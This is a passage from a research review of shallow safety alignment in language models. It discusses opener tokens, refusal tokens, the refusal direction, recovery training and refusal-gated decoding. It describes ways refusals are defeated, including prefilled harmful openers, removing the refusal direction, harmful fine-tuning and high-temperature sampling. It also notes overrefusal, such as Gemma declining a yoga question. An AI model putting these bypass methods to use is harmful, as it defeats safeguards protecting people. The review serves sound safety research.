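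They take the remaining difference between "I" and "Hi" as evidence that the refusal token activates an internal safety state. But the experiment measured only text, and a simpler explanation also fits the results. In an aligned model's training, "I" was often followed by "cannot" after a harmful request, while "Hi" is more likely to lead to a friendly greeting and then to help. "Hi" is therefore a doubtful choice of neutral word, and using several different neutral words would have made a better control.

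The first token influences how a reply ends but does not determine it. In one failure, Vicuna continued the forced "I" as "I have enhanced the code" and did what the attacker wanted. When Gu and colleagues tested an attack designed to defeat their defence, Llama-2 opened with "I'm happy to help!" but then refused to provide the information. None of the 20 prompts in that test produced a harmful reply from any of the four models, but the researchers had built the attack on Llama-2, so it was a weaker test of the other three.

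For larger and newer models, Gu and colleagues report only how refusals begin. Every refusal they collected from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash started with "I". This fits with the decline in apologies that Li and colleagues found, because "I'm sorry" and "I can't" share a first token. "I" is common in refusals, but it also begins many helpful replies. The counts therefore don't support Gu and colleagues' suggestion that advanced models have compressed their safety decisions into that one token. To learn whether the token has a causal role in these models, someone would have to change it and see what follows.

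### Tokens that mean "refuse"

A model has already learned about the words in ordinary openers from other contexts, which can influence how it continues. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, avoided this by adding two tokens with no prior meaning, "refuse" and "respond", to the vocabulary of Llama-3 8B. They put the matching token in front of every reply in the training data.

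The test set had 1,000 requests that the model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Many of the requests it should decline were not dangerous. Some rested on a false premise, lacked necessary information or asked for the model's personal opinions. When the model produced the "refuse" token, it then refused 1,019 times and answered 29 times. When it produced the "respond" token, it refused 46 times and answered 277 times.

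These refusal rates of 97% and 14% make the token an excellent indicator of refusal, but the type of request is a confounder, as it was in the invented example of the idle apology.

Jain and colleagues obtained causal evidence by changing the rule for picking the first token. Their software wrote "refuse" whenever the model gave that token a probability above a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, replies began with "refuse" even on some requests where the model would probably have begun with "respond". The model then refused 22.8% of the 379 requests it should have answered, up from 13.3% with ordinary sampling, an increase of about 36 refusals. The requests and the model's internal settings had not changed, so the new first tokens must account for the increase, apart from any small variation due to sampling.

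One example in the paper uses the question "When did George Orwell write 'The Invisible Man'?" When the reply starts with the "refuse" token, the model answers that H. G. Wells wrote the book, not Orwell. When it starts with "respond", the model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952. The model could evidently produce the correction, but the first token determined whether it did.

Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each kind of reason to refuse. Blocking one token generally reduced refusals of that kind and had little effect on the others. The exception was the token for requests that treat the model as a person. When the researchers blocked it, the model often substituted another refusal token, because these requests can also fit other categories. A request for the model's favourite shares, for example, could also count as unsafe or as needing current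 information.

Many of the 29 answers that followed a "refuse" token included a disclaimer. For example, when asked for its opinion on climate change, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal opinions, then summarized the scientific consensus. Without the token, it left out the disclaimer. In this case the token added a stock phrase, but the model answered either way.

The experiment shows that training alone can give a token at the start of a reply a causal role. It is weaker evidence about "I'm sorry", because no developer designed that phrase to control the reply. A token that controls the reply could still depend on a judgement the model reached before writing it. That is a separate question, and answering it requires examining the activations.

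### Answering before working it out

If the early words of a reply commit a model to continuing in the same direction, the effect should also appear where safety training plays no part, such as in answers to yes-or-no questions. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 such questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether a US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities.

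The first token of the reply was "Yes" or "No" in 98.4% of cases for ChatGPT and 95.7% for GPT-4. A model computes that token in a single pass through its layers, and there are theoretical reasons to think that one pass isn't enough to tell whether a large number is prime or to trace a route through many flights. ChatGPT gave the wrong answer 60% of the time and GPT-4 83% of the time. Both always followed a wrong answer with a justification.

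For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which is 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no. ChatGPT identified about two thirds of its own false claims as false when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The researchers call this hallucination snowballing. They think the model makes false claims that agree with the answer it has already given, even when it could identify those claims as false.

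The rejection rates may somewhat overstate how well the models recognize their own false claims. For the number and flight questions, the correct response to a check on a false claim was no, so a model that tended to say no would do well. The rates also varied widely for ChatGPT, which rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors.

When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the error rates dropped to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, as one would expect if the early "Yes" or "No" had caused the errors. But the instruction both removed the early answer and gave the models many more tokens in which to work on the problem, and the extra computation might have been enough by itself. The researchers didn't replace "No" with "Yes" and let the model continue, so the wrong first word and the false factors could both have come from the same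 faulty initial computation.

The 2025 paper *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* gives a more general account of the likely mechanism, in which earlier false text strengthens the model's learned association with the false outcome. For instance, a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely later on, whether or not he belongs in the answer. On this account, a wrong "No" can lead to a wrong explanation simply by making one more probable, without the model being committed to consistency as a person might be.

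### Single tokens that redirect an answer

Bigelow and colleagues replaced individual tokens in the GPT-3.5 experiments that produced the parenthesis example. Another of their questions asked GPT-3.5 to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. During the first part of the reply, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At the 34th token, the model wrote "Mia", and from then on its final answer was almost always Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the distribution of final answers was completely different.

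They also estimated how often the model would finish a reply without drawing an alternative token that would have greatly changed the likely outcome. The average for each of the seven tasks was between 13% and 33%. Each such alternative was often unlikely, but a reply has many tokens and the chances add up. In most replies, therefore, at least one ordinary random draw could have greatly changed the likely outcome.

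On the task of joining the last letters of names, the abrupt changes tended to come early, but in two sets of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge questions, most came in the middle. This makes sense because an answer that has to be worked out depends on the intermediate steps, while a choice between helping and refusing usually shows in the first few words.

Later studies mostly find that the tokens at such points carry content. In a worked example about financial records, *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) identifies the choice between two years and the choice between "different" and "consistent" as decisive. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branched a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems at selected points. The most common tokens at those points were variables, numbers and operators, and on one set of problems 83% of the points fell in the middle of a key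 reasoning step or right after one. Branching very early often seemed to make the results worse.

Small words sometimes appear at these points, and *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. In one, the model began its solution with "The" and left out that the situation lasted 24 weeks. When the researchers weakened a pattern in its activations that favours common words, the model began with "Each" instead, kept the 24 weeks and got the right answer. But the researchers did not limit this change to the first word, and they present the examples as illustrations rather than as a causal analysis.

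## Why training changes the opening words most

Safety training changes a model's token probabilities most at the start of a reply, as the KL curves for Llama and Gemma showed. The examples developers use for training partly explain this, and the mathematics of training may also contribute.

### What the training examples leave out

Developers usually combine two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies, many of them written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

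People who write example replies to harmful requests put the refusal first. As Qi and colleagues point out, it would be unnatural to write part of the harmful answer and then refuse to continue. The examples therefore show what comes after the request and what comes after "I cannot", but not what should come after "Step 1". If a reply does begin with "Step 1", the model has only what it learned as a base model, which is that a list of steps usually continues.

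Reinforcement learning could fill this gap, because the model writes its own replies and gets a low score when it opens badly, but only while bad openings are common enough to train on. Suppose the model initially opens half its replies to harmful requests with "Sure". Training can easily raise the score by making "Sure" rarer. Once only one reply in 10,000 opens that way, another 100,000 training replies will include about ten that show what the model writes after "Sure", which gives training almost no chance to penalize a harmful continuation.

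This explanation is plausible, but Qi and colleagues couldn't check it against Llama-2's training because Meta has not published the full process. It also doesn't cover every training method. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the rejected reply is a complete harmful answer, the training data does contain the text that follows a harmful opener.

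### How a confident prediction limits learning

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation that covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. They start from autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. In their formal version, for any small number ε, there is a position in the reply after which the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε. So once a refusal is under way, the base model can finish it without further training.

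Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal settings, called weights, to reduce a loss. For each token of an example reply, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and larger gradients lead to larger adjustments. A weight affects p by changing the raw scores of the possible tokens, which the softmax, the exponential formula from the first section, converts into probabilities.

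With only two possible tokens, of probability p and 1 − p, a tiny increase in the first token's score raises its probability at a rate of p(1 − p) and lowers the other's at the same rate. Increasing the second score does the reverse. These four rates form a table called the Jacobian:

J = [ p(1 − p), −p(1 − p) ; −p(1 − p), p(1 − p) ]

Its norm, a measure of its overall size, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries and equals 2p(1 − p). The norm is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and about 0.02 when p = 0.99, so the same change in the scores has about 1/25 as much effect on a nearly certain prediction. Lyu and colleagues prove that the squared norm is below 2ε for a vocabulary of any size.

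The Jacobian alone doesn't determine how much the model learns, because its norm is also about 0.02 when p = 0.01, where the model has the most to learn. The loss contains a logarithm, so its gradient divides the change in p by p. In the two-token case, the loss therefore falls at a rate of 1 − p as the score of the correct token rises.

| Probability of the token in the example | Norm of the Jacobian | Rate at which the loss falls |
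|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and each later token 0.99, the first token affects the scores 99 times as strongly as any later one.

The model uses the same weights at every position, so adjusting them for the first token could also change later predictions. The Jacobian limits this effect too, since nearly certain predictions hardly move when the scores change. Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to many training steps, provided the total change to the weights stays within a limit.

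The main weakness is the assumption of near certainty. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to successive tokens in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5. The researchers argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, but claim only that the measurements support a softer version of their assumption.

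A probability of 0.5 is still far from meeting the theorem's condition. In the two-token case, the Jacobian is largest at this probability, and the loss falls about half as fast as for a completely unexpected token. Qi and colleagues' paper includes a Llama-2 refusal that is 325 tokens long, so its later tokens could together have a larger effect than the first few.

The argument might still hold under the weaker assumption that the base model's range of refusals resembles the examples, even if the model is never certain of the exact wording. Suppose that after "I cannot" the base model gives "help" and "assist" a probability of 0.5 each, and that the example refusals also use each word half of the time. An example with "help" raises that word's score, and an example with "assist" lowers it by the same amount, so on average nothing changes. At the first token, however, every example pushes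 towards refusing, so learning would concentrate there. The theorem does not prove this, but the weaker assumption fits the measured probabilities better.

Qi and colleagues also found some direct evidence of this when they measured gradients at each token position during further training that made Llama-2-7B-Chat less safe. The gradients were much larger over the first few tokens than later, as one would expect if the model assigned a low probability to a compliant opener and a much higher probability to the text after it.

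### A rival explanation

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the pattern to token position. They argue that the training signal weakens for later tokens because those depend on a longer stretch of earlier text. They add that early positions feed into every later prediction, so many parts of the loss adjust the weights that affect them. On this account, safety training is meant to change the whole reply but leaves the later parts incompletely trained.

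The first argument is doubtful. In a transformer, the design these models use, every position passes through the same number of layers and has its own term in the loss, so a late token is no further from its term than an early one. Base models learn to predict the later parts of long documents in the same way. The second argument is right about how information flows, but adjustments that come from later terms improve later predictions, which doesn't explain why the early predictions should change most.

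Bach and colleagues look for incomplete learning in what they call base-favoured tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In their tests with Llama 3 models, these were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, and there were more of them early in the reply than later (45 against 35 for harmful requests). They are an odd sign of incomplete learning, because training has by definition made them less likely, and a position that training left unchanged would have none.

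Their most useful experiment lowered the scores of these tokens as the model wrote, in proportion to the difference between the two models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on replies that already began with four tokens of a harmful answer. The share that continued harmfully fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general tests changed by less than two percentage points. The method amplifies differences that training had already produced, so training must have had some effect beyond the opener. In nearly half of the cases, that effect was too weak to prevent a harmful continuation on its own.

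### Teaching a model to recover

The two accounts differ on late tokens that the base model doesn't expect, which should be hard to train if lateness weakens learning but easy if predictability does. Training a model to recover from a bad start comes close to testing this.

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. The other half, the refusal followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the text broke off in the middle of a step and continued "I cannot fulfill your request". The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers to keep it helpful.

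After the retraining, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher over the later tokens of harmful answers. When a reply already contained 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully in 57% of cases and the retrained one in 4.5%. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. A small number of examples can therefore change late positions considerably, which favours the view that later tokens usually change less because they are predictable, rather than because they come late.

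As a control, Lyu and colleagues gave the same model further training on ordinary refusals only. It still continued harmfully after 75% of 25-token bad starts and 84% of 100-token ones. A version trained to recover from 50-token bad starts continued harmfully after 4% of the 25-token starts and 21% of the 100-token ones. Training on more ordinary refusals evidently doesn't teach recovery, and recovery training works less well on starts longer than those it covers.

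They counted a reply as safe if any refusal phrase from a list appeared in the next 50 tokens, which favours a model trained to write such phrases. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge harmfulness, so their result doesn't depend on matching phrases.

A reply that opens with a refusal may still comply later on. Lyu and colleagues therefore argue that training should teach models to recover at any point in a reply, not just near the start.

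Developers can also limit how much later training changes the opening words. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the task required no harmful replies. When they penalized large changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. In Gemma, ordinary training on the same task hardly changed the rate, so there was little increase to prevent.

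### Moving the change away from the opener

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short piece of text can steer a whole reply, and try to choose a better one. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user intends, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if its decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows, so no second model has to judge the reply.

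They tested this on conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges over several messages. With training, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. With only instructions to use the format, the averages were 66.3% and 71.8%. But the trained models also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On one set of these, the refusal rate rose from 10% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen.

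Ma and colleagues report that the KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. However, they measured it on replies that contain no assessment or decision, because the original model wrote them without the new format. They marked where the decision usually appears in that format, so the peak matches the decision only approximately.

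Changing the decision gives better evidence. When the researchers forced a decision to refuse on 104 harmful requests, every reply was safe, even from the untrained versions. Forcing a decision to comply made the untrained versions much less safe, but the trained versions were still far safer, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision. When the researchers left out the decision and kept the assessment, most of the improvement in safety disappeared.

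The design still concentrates protection, but in a more useful part of the reply. Protection weakened later in the reply, gradually in Llama and much faster in Qwen, where training had extended it only a little deeper.

### Models that don't write from left to right

The models discussed so far produce the first words of a reply first. Diffusion language models can produce words in a different order. They start with every position in the reply blank. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank position and the software keeps some of these predictions, so the tenth word may be settled before the first.

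Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. In the aligned versions, "sorry" and "can't" were concentrated in the first 8% of steps and also near the start of the reply. The researchers then placed "I'm sorry, I can't help you" at different points in otherwise blank 128-token replies from the base versions. A separate safety model judged the results, with these shares of unsafe replies to harmful requests:

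| Position of the forced refusal | LLaDA-8B base | Dream-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| Start of the reply | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| One eighth of the way through | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| One quarter | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Halfway | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| Three quarters | 41.9% | 60.4% |

The refusal was in place before the first step in every case, so the differences must come from its position. Even in a model that doesn't write from left to right, a refusal has the most effect at the start. One likely reason is that a late refusal leaves room for a harmful answer before it. But in LLaDA, even a refusal three quarters of the way through the response halved the rate. A late refusal could not have this effect in an ordinary model, where earlier words never depend on later ones.

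In another test, Wang and colleagues fixed a refusal word at a chosen step if it was the model's top prediction at that point. Doing this at the earliest steps made the base models safer, but doing it after about the eighth had little effect. Later interventions may have been weaker partly because more of the reply was already in place. These experiments measured the effect of refusal words, not how much training changed each position. They suggest that early choices will matter in any model that builds on its own output, though those choices needn't be the opening words.

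### Whether a change of style is a small change

The same concentration appears outside safety training. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from its initial training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users" (quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026).

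Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the aligned Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 varied instructions, always writing its most likely token, and checked how the base version ranked each token given the same preceding text. The aligned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The rest were mostly words such as "Thank", "Here", "However", "sorry" and "cannot", and the difference between the models shrank as the reply went on. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

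Lin and colleagues also gave base models general instructions and three example replies in an assistant's style. On the researchers' own tests, the base models then matched or outperformed the aligned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. This is good evidence that the base models already had most of the knowledge they needed.

Alignment may still have made an important difference, even if it changed few tokens. At each position, the base model received everything the aligned model had written so far. If training changed only the first token of a 100-token refusal, 99% of the positions would count as unchanged, even if the base model alone would have given the harmful instructions. The forced-opener results show how much a few opening tokens can matter.

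Ranks can also hide large changes in probability. Suppose an answer needs ten particular tokens, and both models rank each one first. If the aligned model gives each a probability of 0.95 and the base model 0.5, the aligned model writes all ten about 60% of the time and the base model about 0.1%.

Calling the changed words "stylistic" also assumes part of the conclusion, because they include "I cannot", which is the refusal itself, as well as words like "Thank" that may be stylistic. Even training on style can affect safety. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on replies to instructions written in a particular style made it more likely to comply with harmful requests in a similar style. The effect was larger when the styles matched in meaning than when they shared only their syntax.

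Later work has both supported and qualified the hypothesis. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a version of it that attributes gains in safety to small shifts in the directions of a model's decisions. A small shift inside the model can still have a large effect on what it does, so this is better evidence that the change is small than that it is unimportant.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tries to make the dispute more precise by measuring the shortest program needed to get a given performance from a model. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, much shorter programs were enough to reach the same strong performance after later training. The hypothesis can therefore be right that the abilities were already there, even though training makes them far easier to use.

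*Represented but misread* (2026) is more critical. It compares what models represent about a text with the judgements they give when asked about it. It finds that later training altered weights in the early layers and changed how the models use the text when processing the question. This affected the quality of the judgements as well as their format. In Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, the information available at the point where the model answers declined. The paper concludes that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents the text, but not for the model as a whole.

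## Whether the opening words make the decision or report it

Even if safety training mainly changes the first words of a reply, those words may have little effect on the rest of it. By the time a model starts to write, it has already processed the whole request through all of its layers. If that processing settles whether the model will refuse, "I'm sorry" only reflects a decision already made. Forcing the model to start with a given opener can't rule this out, because doing so overrides the model's own first words.

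Let s be the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and w the opener it then writes. The probability of a refusal is

P(refuse | s) = Σ_w P(w | s) · P(refuse | s, w)

where the sum runs over all possible openers. According to the objection, the last factor is about the same for every w. If the opener has a causal role, the last factor changes with w.

Suppose that for some request, a model has a 98% chance of starting with a refusal opener. It refuses 99% of the time after that opener and 15% of the time after any other, so it refuses about 97% of the time overall. A second model has the same 98% chance of starting with the refusal opener but refuses 97% of the time whichever opener it writes. Someone who could read the models' states before the first word would predict a refusal with the same confidence for both, although the opener has a large effect in the first model and none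 in the second. Evidence that a refusal is predictable in advance therefore doesn't show whether the opener affects the outcome. Showing that requires cases in which the model starts with something other than its usual opener.

### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence that refusals take shape before the first word comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the chat template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. At each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones:

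r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

This gave one candidate for every combination of layer and token. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind. The refusal direction is the candidate that best prevented refusals when they removed it and caused refusals when they added it, with little effect on the model's other behaviour.

To add the direction to an activation x, they replaced x with x + r. To remove it, they replaced x with

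x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1), then r = (3, 4) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For an activation of (3, 6), r̂ · x is 6.6, so removing the direction leaves (3, 6) − 6.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.96, 0.72). The result has no component along r, and whatever else the activation contained is still there.

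The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse far less often and give unsafe replies, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

These results support the objection to some extent, because the researchers found the direction in activations that precede the first word of the reply. But they added or removed it at every token position, including those in the reply, which changed both the opener and everything the model computed afterwards. Removing the direction could have stopped refusals by making "I cannot" unlikely as an opener, by making a refusal unlikely whatever the opener, or both. Telling these apart would require changing the direction while holding the first words fixed.

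### Recognizing harm and preparing to refuse

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it could represent harmfulness rather than refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two in three aligned models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025).

They first left out the template tokens after the instruction, so that the reply directly followed the user's last word. On a standard set of harmful instructions, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2, even though the models could still draw on the whole request. Part of the drop may be a reaction to the unfamiliar format, since a model without the marker for its own turn may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The models still refused most of the instructions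 without the template tokens, but the tokens seem to help them refuse harmful requests.

Zhao and colleagues then compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last template token. At each position, they calculated the average activation for harmful instructions that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered, then checked which average the model's mistakes resembled. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had answered resembled the other harmful ones, and harmless requests that it had refused resembled the other harmless ones. At the last template token, the mistakes instead grouped by whether the model refused.

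Activations at the end of the instruction therefore mostly reflect whether a request is harmful, and those at the end of the template mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. The directions the researchers calculated at the two positions were also quite different, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

To test whether the two directions also have different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question after each instruction, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A harmless instruction should get a "No", which is also a typical word in refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this answer to "Certainly", as if the instruction had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left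 it as "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The refusal direction favours negative words even when "No" means that a request is safe. This weakens the idea that the direction contains a verdict on the request, which the opener then reports. The direction may be closer to a plan for how to begin the reply. If so, its effect could depend heavily on the words the model writes next.

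A model can also recognize that a request is harmful without refusing it. Zhao and colleagues trained the models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of the instruction indicated harmfulness almost as strongly as before. Similarly, some attacks that get past safety training suppressed the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal in place, although attacks that used persuasion sometimes reversed the harmfulness signal too.

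### How well the state before the first word predicts a refusal

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven aligned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, three Gemma 4 models and Llama-3.1-8B. For each one, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from the activations at the last token of the prompt, whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token. Given a random prompt that the model refused and a random one that it didn't, the classifier scored the refused prompt higher between 99.2% and 99.6% of the time.

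These figures are impressive, but half of the test prompts were harmful and half were benign. Because models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer benign ones, a classifier that detected only harmfulness could also do well. The figures would be stronger evidence if they came from harmful prompts alone, only some of which the model refused.

Howard and colleagues also used the logit lens to look at when the words of a refusal appear inside Qwen2.5-7B. This method converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as though that layer were the last one. In 17 refusals that began "I'm sorry, but I", they checked at each layer whether "sorry" was the top prediction for its place in the reply. In every case, it first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23 of 28.

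The researchers conclude that the refusal precedes its wording. This is true of the order in the text, because the classifier reads the prompt's last token and "sorry" is the third token of the reply. But it doesn't show that a refusal forms in the early layers and is put into words in the late ones. The classifier they selected for this model reads layer 22, which is about the layer where "sorry" appears, and the two measurements come from different tokens. Words also tend to become readable only near the end of a network, because the last layers produce them. The researchers caution that the lens result doesn't identify the point at which the model decides to refuse.

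### When a random draw loses a refusal

If the state before the first word determined the outcome, every sample from the same prompt would end the same way. Howard and colleagues tested this by sampling at a temperature of 2. If one opener had a 99% chance and a single alternative had a 1% chance, this temperature would raise the alternative's chance to about 9%. The software removed the least likely tokens at each step to keep the text coherent.

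When the researchers drew ten samples for each prompt that a model had refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of the samples were still refusals. But depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts had at least one coherent sample that was not a refusal.

All ten samples start from the same internal state, as in the one-prompt design described earlier, so only the random draws can explain why some refuse and others don't. The words the model happens to write therefore affect whether it refuses.

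The published figures suggest that the lost refusals probably did not all come from borderline prompts, for which the internal score was low from the start. Even the weakest classifier misordered only 0.8% of pairs of one refused and one non-refused prompt. If more than 8% of the refused prompts had each scored lower than at least a tenth of the non-refused ones, more than 0.8% of pairs would have been in the wrong order. So at least 92% of refused prompts scored higher than about nine tenths of the non-refused ones. Since at least 14.5% of refused prompts lost a refusal in some sample, at least 6.5% must have had a high score and lost one anyway. This assumes that the classifiers work as well on the prompts in the sampling test as on those used to check them, which is reasonable because three quarters of the test prompts came from the same collection.

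Randomly sampling an unlikely word can therefore make a model comply when the internal score predicted a refusal. But the experiment doesn't show which word causes this, because a high temperature affects every token in the reply. A model might open with "I'm sorry" and then comply after an unlikely word in the second sentence.

The way the refusals changed supports the other side. For prompts that the test sets labelled harmful and Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, the samples divided as follows.

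| Outcome | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opener | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent reply that did not refuse | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Garbled or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Standard openers became about 25 percentage points less common, but replies that did not refuse became only 2 points more common. If refusing depended on "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", refusals should have fallen much more. The model mostly refused in another way, for example by starting "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice" and then pointing out that burglary is illegal.

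This is good evidence that the model's state at the end of the prompt favours refusal in general, and not just one phrase. It is weaker evidence that openers don't matter, because many of the replacement openers, such as calling the request illegal, also lead towards a refusal.

A different refusal opener may also weaken the model's internal refusal signal. On 91 harmful prompts, 57% of the samples at a temperature of 2 began with the same four tokens as the greedy refusal, and another 19% used a different refusal opener. One internal pattern associated with refusal was active at 56.1% of the first four positions when the opener matched the greedy one, and at 26.3% when the model used a different refusal opener. The comparison is not conclusive, because the pattern comes from one of the last layers and partly responds to the refusal wording itself. Some prompts may also produce both unusual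 openers and weaker signals.

Howard and colleagues built a method called refusal-gated decoding, which relies on the predictability of refusals. The software starts writing the greedy reply and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openers. If the text stops matching, usually after a token or two, the software discards it and samples a reply at the high temperature as usual. If the text still matches, the software finishes the greedy refusal and returns it. This raised the average share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3% and made other replies only 2% to 4% slower.

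The method works because the opener is a very good indicator of whether a reply is a refusal. Among 8,512 greedy refusals from the seven models, only 31 began as if the model would comply and then explicitly declined, and in 29 of those the model declined before giving any of the requested content. Another 29 refusals began as if the model would comply but never explicitly declined. The method's success doesn't show that the opener causes the rest of the reply, because the software keeps the entire greedy reply, not just its first words.

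### Reasoning models that always begin with "Okay"

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, and its opening may be unrelated to whether the model will refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied three such models, which were Llama and Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. When they sampled the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions on harmful requests, the vast majority of outputs began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused.

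These models open nearly every reply with "Okay", so the word barely helps predict which replies will be refusals and can't explain why some are and others aren't. It could still make refusals less common overall. Resampling can't test this, because alternatives such as "I" are too rare. In the last layer, Yang and colleagues found a probability of 0.55 for "Okay" and 0.45 for "Alright", which left practically nothing for "I".

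Yang and colleagues compared each reasoning model with an ordinary aligned model from the same family by measuring how strongly the activations at each token pointed in a set of refusal directions. This refusal signal was partly similar in the two models while they processed a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, it remained strong in the ordinary model and dropped in the reasoning model. The gap widened by 189% of the signal's average size in the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100% in the 14-billion Qwen pair and 20% in the 7-billion Qwen pair. They call this "onset refusal collapse".

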